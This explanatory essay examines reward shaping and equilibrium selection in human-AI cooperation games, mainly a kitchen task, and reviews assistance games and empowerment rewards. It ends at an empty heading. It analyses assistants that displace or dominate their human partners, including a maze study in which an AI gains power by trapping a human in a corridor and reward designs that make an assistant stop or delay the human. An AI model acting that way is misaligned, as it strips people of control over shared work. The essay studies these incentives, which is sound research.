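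Both players were programs that used Q-learning. Each treated the other as part of the environment, usually took the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes took a random one. Devlin and Kudenko compared pairs without shaping to pairs with a good potential and pairs with a bad one. They ran each version 100 times, with 100,000 three-move episodes per run.

The good potential was 5 at the start, 10 on entering the risky branch, 15 after a match and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 1, this gave the players +5 for taking the risk, +5 for matching and −10 for failing to match. The bad potential assigned the 15 to a mismatch instead, so failing to match gave +5 and matching gave −10.

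Without shaping, the players reached the best outcome, a match, 72 per cent of the time. They reached it 100 per cent of the time with the good potential and 0 per cent with the bad one. Pairs with the good potential also learned faster, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to match than unshaped pairs ever became.

The pairs with the bad potential settled on the safe branch instead of learning to mismatch, even though mismatching had the highest potential in the game. They settled within 10,000 episodes, whereas the unshaped pairs took 29,000. A likely explanation is that the early rewards made the players mismatch often enough for the first player to learn to avoid the risky branch, which left them little opportunity to practise matching.

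In a further test, Devlin and Kudenko replaced the potential with plain bonuses of 5, 10 and 30 for entering the start state, the risky branch and the mismatch. These pairs did learn to mismatch. The last bonus made a mismatch worth 30 − 10 = 20, while a match was worth only 10, so they kept mismatching even though it lost 10 points of real reward. This joint policy is not an equilibrium of the original game.

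These results are the best evidence for steering by potentials. Choosing the wrong potential lowered the players' score by 1 point per episode, from 10 to 9, while choosing the wrong bonus lowered it by 20. The first loss is small partly because the safe branch is nearly as good as a match, and a bad potential could do more harm in a game with a worse equilibrium. In the salad example, a potential that led both cooks to salad B would halve their score.

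### Shaping one player and leaving the other alone

Both players in that experiment received shaping rewards, but when one player is human, only the assistant can receive them. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) provides some evidence on this one-sided case. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player a higher reward whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game is repeated, lasting cooperation can be an equilibrium, because each player can respond to a defection by defecting in later rounds. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so this game too has a better equilibrium and a worse one.

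Babes and colleagues found that a shaped program could lead a learning opponent, encouraging it to cooperate stably. Devlin and Kudenko summarise the result as a shaped player leading an unshaped one to a joint policy with a higher average reward. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the shaped program followed by learning a best response. Better-known methods could either lead or follow, but not both.

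Babes and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and players in the prisoner's dilemma don't share a score. Leading may well be easier in a kitchen, where the partner has nothing to gain from exploiting a helpful assistant. But leading works only if the partner adapts. If the human always idles, the best response is to work alone, and an assistant that learns well will do that whichever potential shapes its reward.

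An assistant that leads may also dominate, since it settles which equilibrium the pair ends up in. The good potential in the coordination game largely avoids this problem by giving the same value to matching on a and matching on b, so it encourages the players to match without favoring either action. A kitchen potential could do something similar by rising when the human has an onion within reach, wherever the human likes to stand. A potential that rises only when the human stands by the left-hand pot would impose the designer's convention.

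### Potentials from pictures and sentences

Writing potentials by hand is manageable in a game with six states. For larger games, recent work uses models trained on images and text to produce the potentials.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of eleven in a simulated football game where the only reward was for scoring a goal. Their program draws each state as a diagram of the pitch and compares it with a sentence such as "The blue team is performing a coordinated attack." CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scores how closely the two match, and that score is the potential. Every 50 rounds of training, a second model takes a replay as input and selects the next sentence from a list the researchers wrote.

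Against the harder opponent, the teams without this shaping got stuck in a pattern resembling displacement. One player dribbled towards the goal while the others ran to the far sideline or gathered in a corner. The shaped team learned to keep a formation and pass, and it won more often. The paper shows the win rates only as curves. Against the easier opponent, the shaped team learned more slowly but also won more often in the end.

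Ma and colleagues also tried a potential that used data from the 2018 World Cup to rate each ball position by how likely it was to lead to a goal. Against the harder opponent, the win rate of the team trained with this potential levelled off early, as it did for the teams with no shaping. The comparison suggests that it matters whether the potential describes teamwork or only the position of the ball, though the two potentials also differed in other ways. The researchers call the solo dribble a local optimum, a policy that small changes don't improve, but they didn't show that it was an equilibrium.

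In Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MARS-RA*, the potential comes from judgements about who is contributing. Two to four simulated robots have to get through a gate without colliding, herd sheep or collect balls. During training, a model that can interpret images looks at the views from two robots' cameras and judges which robot is contributing more to the team. The program turns these judgements into a score c for each robot, chosen so that the probability of robot i winning a comparison with robot j is

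P(i beats j) = exp(c_i) / [exp(c_i) + exp(c_j)].

It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and each robot's share is its potential.

With this shaping, the robots succeeded in 52 per cent of episodes at the gate, 68 per cent with the sheep and 46 per cent with the balls. Without shaping, the same learning method succeeded in 2, 6 and 3 per cent. Multiplying the potential by 5 reduced the success rates to 40, 51 and 39 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tested the gate policy on two real robots, which got through without a collision in 16 of 25 attempts. On Overcooked, their method did about as well as the strongest method they compared it with, and better in the Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination layouts. The robots' gains from shaping are large, but robots that almost never succeed without it may have lacked a signal to learn from. The results therefore don't show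 how much of the gain came from reaching a better equilibrium and how much from faster learning.

This potential would also be a poor choice for an assistant. With two players, the shares add up to 1, so the assistant's potential rises only when the judge thinks the human is doing a smaller share of the work. The equilibria would not change, but the assistant's initial estimates would favour working alone. A designer would do better to ask the model whether the human has something useful to do.

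Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, go further and learn an entire replacement for the reward. Because the replacement is not a potential, it preserves the equilibria under a different condition. In a deterministic game, they stay the same if the new reward ranks each player's possible episodes exactly as the original did, whatever fixed policies the others follow. Training only approximates that ranking. They tested the method on a grid where agents had to keep reaching new goals without blocking each other. Agents earned the original reward by stepping onto points along a planned route, but received it only once every 20 steps. Over training, 16 agents collected a total of 2,156 points of original reward with the learned reward, 1,307 with a hand-made potential based on distance to the goal, and 1,213 with no shaping.

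But the agents with the highest total had hardly learned the task. At the low level of exploration in that experiment, all 16 together reached about one goal every two episodes. More exploration raised this to roughly eight goals per episode. Abboud and Gal explain that agents could collect points by moving back and forth along the route. This incentive came from the original reward, so adding a potential to that reward would not have removed it.

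The distance potential did little to improve coordination either. On new maps, 16 agents had 2.96 collisions per step with it, 2.88 with no shaping, and 1.96 with the learned reward. A potential that measures only an agent's own distance from its goal contains no information about whether the agent is in another agent's way. An assistant's potential has the same gap if it depends on the number of onions in the pot but not on what the human is doing.

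None of these three projects tested its programs with human partners. Programs controlled all 22 footballers, and the agents in the other two projects were simulated or, at the gate, robots. People chose what the potentials measured, for instance by writing the football sentences and deciding what the image model should judge. The football paper describes its policies as closer to human common sense, but its evidence is match statistics and a description of play.

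### What the designer has to know already

One objection is that a designer who can assign high potentials to the helpful states must already know which states are helpful, and so might as well program the helpful behaviour directly.

The designer's knowledge can be rough. In the passing example, any potential above 10 for the passed state is enough to make the assistant try passing, so the designer doesn't need to know that v is 12. The designer can even be wrong about whether passing is worthwhile. Suppose v is really 8 and the human delivers every time. With a learning rate of 0.5, the assistant's estimate falls from 20 to 14, 11 and 9.5, so after three passes, working alone looks better to it. By then the team has lost 5.4 points in total. If the designer had programmed the assistant to pass, the team would keep losing 1.8 points every episode.

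The designer may also be able to describe a plan without knowing the value of any state. Devlin's thesis includes a method for turning an abstract plan for several agents into a potential, even when parts of the plan conflict. In a kitchen, the plan might be "the assistant fetches, the human fills the pot, either one serves". The image and language models reduce the designer's work further, because the designer writes a sentence or a question and the model rates the states.

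But experience corrects a bad guess only when the score reveals it and the players keep exploring. In the coordination game, the bad potential led the players away from matching, and after that they rarely saw the evidence that would have changed their estimates. A designer who misunderstands the task can therefore leave a team worse off than it would have been without shaping.

The objection is strongest when the equilibria are tied, which is also when potentials are most useful. When v = 10, the designer's choice determines whether the human takes part, and the team reward is the same either way. If a particular person would rather chop onions than deliver soup, the score won't reflect that, so the designer has to know it already or learn it from the person.

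## The case against: displacement that scores better stays better

If the human's delivery is worth 9 points instead of 10, the potential no longer decides the outcome. Working alone still returns 9, while passing returns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 at best, so the assistant that displaces its partner is now playing optimally. No choice of potential alters this. Let Φ be A at the start, B once the human holds the ingredient, C once the assistant has begun working alone, and 0 at the end. With shaping, the two returns are

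passing: 8.1 + (0.9B − A) − 0.9B = 8.1 − A

working alone: 9 + (0.9C − A) − 0.9C = 9 − A

B and C drop out, A lowers both returns equally, and the gap stays at 0.9. A larger B changes only how long the assistant takes to learn this.

In every game, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves their ranking. If the top-ranked policy displaces the human, it therefore stays at the top after shaping. Policy invariance sounds like a safety property because people tend to picture a good policy in that position.

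No bonus that reorders the bad policies comes with a general guarantee of protecting the good ones. By the converse of the invariance theorem, only potentials have that guarantee, and a potential leaves the order of the bad policies unchanged. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove in *Calculus on MDPs* that the converse still holds when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as different actions can lead to different next states.

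*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* proves that shaping also preserves the ranking of individual episodes, provided the potential has the same value in every starting state. If six soups served beside an idle partner outrank five soups made together, they still do after shaping. The paper also proves a kind of converse, that a reward's ranking of all gambles over episodes determines the reward, except for shaping of this kind, a positive scale factor, and rewards for moves that can never occur. A designer who prefers the five shared soups therefore has a preference that the team reward doesn't include and a potential can't add.

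### The price of a pass

A plain bonus can change the assistant's choice. If the assistant gets 2 points for passing, it passes, because the return from passing becomes 8.1 + 2 = 10.1, which is more than the 9 from not passing. Giving the human the turn this way lowers the team's own return, which excludes the bonus, by 0.9, from 9 to 8.1.

Any bonus above 0.9 would have had the same effect here. The size of the bonus matters when v, the value of the human's delivery, varies. With a bonus of 2, the assistant passes whenever 0.9v + 2 is more than 9, or when v is more than about 7.8. The designer is in effect willing to give up as much as 2 points of return to let the human take part. Someone has to decide how much return to give up, and a potential cannot express that decision.

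Garrido-Merchán makes the same distinction using the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and adding potential-based shaping to each player's reward doesn't change that. But if each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation pays each player 6, a lone defection pays 5 and mutual defection pays 2, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be the right engineering decision, but insists that the designer report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it. The same rule applies to a bonus for passing, or any other reward designed to value the human's part.

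### When displacement earns more

Passing can return only 8.1 even if the human's soup is no worse. The table lists the return from passing to several partners. Working alone returns 9 in every case.

| Human partner | Return from passing | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers 12 points every time | 10.8 | Pass |
| Delivers 12 points three times in four | 8.1 | Work alone |
| Delivers 10 points nine times in ten | 8.1 | Work alone |
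| Delivers 10 points, but one step late | 8.1 | Work alone |
| Delivers 9 points every time | 8.1 | Work alone |

Slowness is probably the most common of these. Carroll and colleagues tested a program that planned as if its partner would move optimally. Its score fell steeply when it played with a model of human play, and they attributed much of the drop to the model moving far more slowly than an optimal partner would.

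Part of the penalty for slowness comes from the discount factor. If the human delivers 10.5 points one step late, passing is worth about 8.5 when γ is 0.9, and working alone is worth 9. When γ is 0.99, passing is worth about 10.3 and working alone 9.9, so passing is better. A designer can therefore sometimes turn displacement into help by raising γ, but this also changes the problem, because it changes how much a delay matters.

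In a full kitchen, a partner's slowness alone doesn't make displacement optimal, because two cooks can work at the same time and even a slow one adds soups if they keep out of each other's way. Displacement raises the score when the human's part takes more of the assistant's time than it saves, for instance when both wait for the same pot or have to squeeze past each other. Human partners can also slow each other down this way. When Carroll and colleagues prepared their recordings of human pairs, they discarded those that scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone, which they put at 220 points for Cramped Room in about 1,200 steps. Such a pair would have scored higher if one of the two had stood aside.

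The team reward gives people no credit for taking part, even when including them barely lowers the score. In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, Biswas and colleagues had several trained programs play with copies of themselves. Two of them, COLE and HSP, each scored 120 points, but the COLE pair made about ten constructive hand-overs and the HSP pair fewer than two. When the programs played with people, scores rose with hand-overs in the kitchen that required cooperation (a correlation of 0.81) but hardly at all in Counter Circuit (0.19). Because participation adds nothing to the reward, an optimal assistant works alone whenever that is even slightly faster, whether the gain is 0.09 or 9.

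### The human in the training game

Every entry in the table and the guarantee itself depend on the human's policy. The invariance proofs for several players, including Abboud and Gal's, take the other players' policies as given. They don't address whether those policies resemble how the eventual human player will behave.

Carroll and colleagues trained their assistant with a model of a human player, so the best policy in training was the best response to that model. Suppose real people resemble the first row of the table and the model resembles the second. The assistant learns to work alone, which is the best response to the model, and then loses 10.8 − 9 = 1.8 points of return every time it plays with a person. Potential-based shaping can't fix this, because it doesn't change which policy is the best response to the model.

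Weak models are a problem. Most of Carroll and colleagues' models played about as well as an average person in three of the five layouts, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The researchers suspect that this gave the assistant wrong expectations in those two layouts and hurt its results with people. Some models also got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck model move at random.

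Unlike people, the models also didn't learn during play. In Cramped Room, the self-play programs kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. Someone who fumbles two passes and then delivers the next ten is worth waiting for, but an assistant trained with a fixed model never encounters such a partner, so training gives it no reason to let a partner practise.

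A human model can also lack a whole way of playing. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a program to generate many different simulated partners and then trains an assistant to play with them. In one version, the program's examples came from partners that had no strategies involving tomatoes. The generated partners had none either, and the resulting assistant did poorly with people. Presumably handing over a tomato never helped during training, because no partner used one. The best results with people came from a version that also used recordings of human play, which improves the human model and is unrelated to shaping.

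*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) deliberately trained its assistant with a mix of partners that included untrained ones, which play badly. The assistant outscored its rivals with every kind of simulated partner, and by the widest margin when the partner was untrained. But with an untrained partner, nearly all the score has to come from the assistant, so it presumably learned, in part, to manage alone.

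That is useful insurance, but it could lead the assistant to displace a competent person if it can't tell competent partners from incompetent ones. Suppose half the training partners always deliver 12 points and the other half never deliver. Passing is then worth 5.4 on average, so an assistant that can't distinguish them works alone with both, while one that recognises the good partners passes to them and earns 10.8.

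### A human and a faster learner in a maze

An assistant might also gain by limiting what the human can do, which would give it a reason to dominate the human as well as displace them. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied this in *Instrumental convergence*, published on the Alignment Forum, using a simulated human and AI in a small maze. They wanted to know how much future value each position offered each player.

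Harris and simonsdsuo gave the human a random goal, defined as a reward between 0 and 1 for every possible arrangement of the two players. The human learned its best policy for that goal while the AI moved at random. They then froze the human's policy, gave the AI a goal and let it learn its best response. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that they seem not to change. After repeating this for many pairs of goals, they calculated each player's "power" in each arrangement, which is the average reward per step the player can expect from there on, with later steps counting for less.

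When both players always have the same goal, their powers agree perfectly because they receive the same reward at every step. But with unrelated goals, arrangements in the maze that gave one player more power tended to give the other less. Across the 961 arrangements, the correlation between their powers was −0.54 for short-sighted players (γ = 0.1) and −0.32 for far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99).

Harris and simonsdsuo then stopped the players from occupying the same cell. For short-sighted players, the conflict eased slightly, to −0.45, because both did better by staying apart. For far-sighted players, it grew from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI now had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, though such positions had given it no visible benefit at lower discount factors.

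The AI in this study plays a best response to a fixed human policy, the case the invariance theorem covers. If blocking the corridor is the AI's best move for some pair of goals, it remains the best move under every potential. A shared score brings the two cooks closer to having identical goals, which is some reassurance about blocking, but their goals still differ if the human also wants a say in how the kitchen runs. Power in this sense doesn't rule out displacement either, because it measures the reward the human can expect and not how much of the work they do, so a human whose assistant makes all the soup would still have a lot of power.

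The study is small, and Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. Their simulated human never reacts to the AI, whereas a person who found the corridor blocked once would probably stay out of it.

### Where potentials keep their use

*SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that potential-based shaping adds no side effects for a learner to exploit, and this holds for displacement. If v is 12, passing beats working alone by 1.8 with any potential, even one that a careless designer has set highest when the assistant does everything. A plain bonus of 3 for the assistant's own deliveries would raise the return from working alone to 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, above the 10.8 for passing, and so create an incentive to displace. Mistakes in the potential therefore don't change which choice scores better, but potential-based shaping also doesn't correct mistakes in the team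 reward.

How much the argument matters in practice depends on why assistants work alone. Biswas and colleagues attribute much of the poor cooperation they found to training in which assistants rarely try cooperative strategies and so settle on solitary ones. If they are right, a potential may be enough, because it changes what the assistant tries. A designer can check this by training one assistant on the score alone and another with an added incentive to cooperate, then comparing their team scores, not counting the incentive.

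In a similar experiment, Biswas and colleagues added 0.3 times a measure of constructive hand-overs to the training reward for three existing methods. Over 5 million steps, hand-overs increased and the task reward stayed about the same. This suggests that helping and working alone earned nearly the same task reward in that setting, though the researchers call the experiments preliminary and report them only as training curves.

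When two options score exactly the same, the potential determines which one the assistant chooses, and when they score nearly the same, it may do so for a long time. With v = 9.9, passing returns 8.91, only 0.09 less than working alone. If the score varies from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 10, the assistant would need roughly 100,000 episodes of each option to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. A potential that favours passing could therefore keep the human involved throughout a shorter training run. But this lasts only until the assistant detects that working alone scores slightly more, so a better learner would stop passing sooner.

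Finally, some people want the assistant to do the work. Someone who only wants lunch is better served by an assistant that works alone, and would find one that keeps passing them the ingredient a nuisance. Involving the human can also leave them with the drudgery. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues' assistant let the human model do most of the hard work. Another person may want to cook. A bonus of 2 for passing would suit that person, but each pass would reduce the return by 0.9 points for the one who wants lunch. Both have the same team reward, so training on it gives an assistant no incentive to treat them differently.

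## Changing the reward: the human's goal and the human's control

Researchers have proposed two replacements for the team reward. In an assistance game, the assistant receives the same reward as the human and has to infer what that reward is from the human's behaviour. The other proposal rewards the assistant for how much control the human has over what happens next, regardless of what the human wants. Both changes are meant to make different policies optimal, so neither preserves policy invariance.

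### A game scored by the human's reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game in which a human and a robot share one reward. Its states, actions, transition rule and discount factor work as in the cooperative games described so far. The addition is a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants. The reward for a step is

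R(s, a_H, a_A; θ),

where a_H is the human's action and a_A the assistant's. The human knows θ. The assistant knows only how likely each possible θ is at the start, and its policy can use nothing but the states and actions it has seen since. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that the paper's title refers to, infers a person's reward from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two problems with using it directly. First, a robot that adopted the reward it inferred from someone's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as they would if nobody were watching, but making coffee as fast as possible is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. In an assistance game, the robot is rewarded when the human gets coffee, so the human benefits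 from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, without a separate reward for teaching or learning.

Their example is a small office-supply game. The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human working alone would make two paperclips, for 1.04 points, instead of one of each, for 1 point. But a robot that sees two paperclips may conclude that the human much prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8 points. If the human makes one of each and the robot takes this to mean that the two are worth about the same, it makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. The human then loses 0.04 points on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

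Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always a best joint policy in which the assistant tracks only the current state and its current probabilities for θ. This policy is the best the players could do if they agreed on it beforehand. When several joint policies are equally good, a real human and assistant may follow different ones, and the paper leaves this problem to later work. An assistance game therefore still has equilibria to choose between, and a potential could help with the choice.

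The two people from the kitchen fit into such a game. Let v be 9, and let θ be the extra value the human puts on delivering the soup in person, which is 0 for the person who wants lunch and 2 for the person who wants to cook. If the assistant works alone, the return is 9 with either person. Passing returns 8.1 with the first person and 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 with the second. An assistant that gives probability p to the human wanting to cook expects 8.1 + 1.8p from passing, so it should pass when p is above one half. If the human picks up an apron or walks towards the ingredient, p goes up.

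This works only because the designer included a wish to take part among the possible values of θ. If the list had contained only "wants onion soup" and "wants tomato soup", nothing the human did could have led the assistant to conclude that they want to cook. The assistant would study their movements to find out which soup to make, and then make it alone, because 9 is more than 8.1. A potential on the history could help it identify the soup sooner but couldn't add the missing wish to the list. So when the human's reward as written omits taking part, an assistance game does not prevent displacement, even if the assistant plays it well.

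### AssistanceZero and the house in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) count fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier assistance games. The game in their paper, *AssistanceZero*, has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. It takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a block-building game, on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. The goal is to build a house from a blueprint that only the human can see. Either player can move, place a block or break one. Both players gain 1 point when an action brings the structure closer to the blueprint and lose 1 point when an action takes it further away.

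Without discounting, the points over an episode add up to the number of corrections the structure needed at the start minus the number it still needs at the end. The human therefore gets the same total reward for the same progress on the house, whether or not they helped build it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. They trained and tested each assistant with a human model that completed 70.8 per cent of a house on its own, using 200 building actions. The assistant trained with ordinary PPO contributed nothing. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places the wrong blocks and loses points, so it learns to build little. Its reward is also noisy because much of it depends on what the human does.

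AssistanceZero separates prediction from the choice of actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero's simulations rely on known rules and a known winning condition, but an assistant isn't given the human's goal or next action, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both. For each position, the network gives a probability for every type of block in every cell of the finished house, and a probability for every action the human might take next. The search tries an action for the assistant, samples a human action from the predictions, computes the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. After many repetitions, the program trains the network to choose actions that match the search results.

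With the same human model, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The pair completed 79.8 per cent, and the human model took 158 actions, down from 200. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage came from what the network had learned.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had to choose a human model to train their assistant with. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and found that models trained only to imitate these people built too slowly, while models trained only to earn reward built far faster than people do. Assistants trained with the reward-only models did worst when paired with other human models. Assistants trained with models that combined imitation with search did best, and Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these human models to compare their assistant with two baselines. The first baseline predicts the human's next action and takes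 it when confident, much as autocomplete does. The second is the first baseline trained further to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then took part in a study in which, after a practice round, each built the same house four times, in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero's handling of corrections impressed participants.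 When it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others.

When the human takes fewer actions, the assistant may be helping them or displacing them, and the reward in this game doesn't distinguish between the two. The human stays involved because the assistant doesn't fully know the design. It can dig out a foundation knowing almost nothing about the house, but it has to watch the human to learn about the final decorations. Once it is sure of the design, it has no reason to leave any block for the human, and an assistant that guesses better reaches that point sooner. This suits someone who just wants a house, but if the human enjoys building, θ would need to include that enjoyment. The assistant would then have to infer it from the way the human places blocks, which looks much the same whether or not they enjoy it.

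### Crediting one player's work

To make PPO's reward less noisy, Laidlaw and colleagues tried giving the assistant points only for its own actions. The share of the house it built rose slightly, from 2.2 to 3.5 per cent. They warn in a footnote that this is no longer an assistance game, and that the assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can take the actions itself. The assistant earns 1 point for placing a correct block but nothing if the human places it. In the passing example, this assistant would work alone even with v = 12, although passing is better for the team.

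A designer could make the opposite change and reward only the human's gain, which is what the human achieves with the assistant minus what they would have achieved without it. Suppose that without help, the human would fetch an ingredient and deliver a 9-point soup for a return of 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. With a pass from the assistant, the human delivers the soup one step sooner for a return of 8.1, so the gain is 0.81. If the assistant works alone and leaves the human nothing to do, the human achieves 0 and the gain is −7.29.

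Subtracting 7.29 does not change which choice is better, because the same amount comes off both, just as a potential takes the same amount off every policy. Counting only the human's deliveries does change the optimum. The subtraction helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions earned a reward. Without it, an assistant idling beside an expert would look very helpful, because an expert scores well whatever the assistant does. To remove that effect, the designer needs a good estimate of how each partner would have done alone.

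This reward makes displacement unprofitable, but it also leads the assistant to pass when working alone would be better for the team. If the human's delivery is worth only 1 point, passing gives the human 0.9, while the assistant working alone gives them nothing. The assistant therefore passes, which loses the team 8.1 points and leaves a human who only wants lunch to make all of it.

### Empowerment in bits

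Rewarding the human's control needs a measure of control. The usual one is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. For a state s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the person's next action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state some steps later, and the maximum runs over all the ways the person could choose between actions. I is the mutual information,

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

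H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and k equally likely outcomes have log₂ k bits. Mutual information is therefore the reduction in uncertainty about the later state from learning which action the person took.

Suppose a human holding an onion can put it in the left pot or the right pot. If it stays where they put it, their choice determines which of two outcomes occurs, and their empowerment is 1 bit. If the assistant moves the onion to the other pot one time in ten, knowing the human's choice still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about where the onion will end up, so empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. If the assistant moves it half the time, both pots are equally likely whatever the human chooses, so empowerment is zero and the assistant dominates in the sense of making the human's choices irrelevant.

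Displacement is harder to capture, because a human who can walk in four directions has 2 bits of empowerment over their own position even if the assistant makes every soup. To measure this loss, the designer must define S′ to describe the soups but not people's positions.

Computing the maximum is difficult in all but small games, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes one that Du and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training assistants. It moves a simulated human at random for a while and measures the variance of their final position. This takes little computation but is crude. A human who can reach only positions 0 and 10 on a line has a variance of 25, while one who can reach any position from 1 to 8 has a variance of 5.25, despite having 3 bits of choice instead of 1. Variance also rises when the floor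 is slippery, even though slipping reduces the human's control.

In 2024, Myers and colleagues used effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the policy the person actually follows, so there is no maximum to compute. A neural network can learn to estimate it from examples of which actions led to which later states. But someone with a fixed habit, such as always using the left pot, has no effective empowerment, even if they are free to use the right one. Both methods were developed in grid worlds and simple video games.

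### The same measure as a reward and as a potential

In the passing example, suppose a human has 1 bit of empowerment when holding the ingredient, because they can either serve it or put it aside, and none in every other state. Let v be 9, so the team reward favours working alone by 9 to 8.1.

If the designer adds a reward of 2 points per bit for each state the game enters, passing returns 8.1 + 2 = 10.1 and becomes optimal, just as it did with a plain bonus of 2 for passing.

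If the designer uses the same 2 points per bit as a potential, a pass earns 1.8 points, and the delivery, which ends the human's choice, subtracts the same amount after discounting. Passing still returns 8.1, so working alone is still optimal, and the measure can no longer make the assistant give up soup for the human's sake.

However, using empowerment as a reward gives the assistant an incentive to delay the human, which using it as a potential avoids. If the human hesitates for one step before serving, the soup's contribution drops to 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, but the assistant receives 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 for the human's control. The total of 11.09 is higher than the 10.1 for a prompt delivery, so the assistant gains from the delay. Many goals, like serving the soup, involve giving up options. A spacecraft in flight can reach many more positions than one on the ground, so an assistant rewarded only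 for the pilot's empowerment would have a reason to keep the spacecraft from landing.

A designer can include empowerment in the reward and add a separate potential to speed up training. The guarantee then applies to the new reward, so the potential preserves the policies that are optimal when the reward includes the human's control, including any that keep the human hovering.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

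Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to programs that suggest code as a person types, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They object that existing assistants write a large block of code, get part of it wrong and leave the person to find and fix the mistake. They want an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the person needs to make a decision.

Their method, called Empower, takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model how predictable the continuation is. It keeps the longest continuation for which

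−log₂ P(next i tokens | text so far) < η,

where tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process and η is a threshold. With η = 0.32, the model must give the whole continuation a probability of at least about 0.8. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6, the first three together have a probability of 0.91 and all four have 0.55, so the method keeps three. It then trains the assistant to produce those three and stop.

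A person's choice of the next token can't carry more information about the future text than the choice itself contains, so predictable text gives the person little empowerment, and they lose little when the assistant writes it. Text can also be hard to predict without giving the person much empowerment. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and still have no effect on what the program does.

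Empower adds no reward term and uses no reinforcement learning. The assistant learns to imitate selected text, so the invariance theorem has no shaped reward to apply to. Empower still changes the assistant's aim, since an assistant trained to finish the program would have no reason to stop at the fourth token.

The language model Gemma-3-27B wrote the training programs as attempts at 4,138 programming problems. The same model played the human programmer in the main simulated test. This programmer solved more than twice the share of problems with an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B that used Empower as with the strongest alternative. Empower also outperformed the alternatives when a different model played the human.

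Eighteen people then tried Empower on one of two Python problems. Each worked alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. The other assistant was the same model without Empower's training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 people (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and they later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from Empower. Sixty-one per cent said Empower's suggestions were more relevant, but that difference could easily be chance.

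Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and its suggestions were about half as long, so people may have just liked being interrupted less. The simulated tests included versions trained to write short suggestions of fixed or random length, but the human study did not. The human study also used η = 4, chosen after a pilot. This is a loose definition of "obvious", since it lets the assistant write anything to which the model gives a probability above one in sixteen.

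The lay summary of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, written for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, interprets the result as showing that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them the interesting work. In a kitchen, such an assistant would fetch the onions and let the human choose the soup. This protects the human against dominance by the assistant, but a human who likes fetching onions would still lose that task because it is predictable.

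### Power as the number of goals within reach

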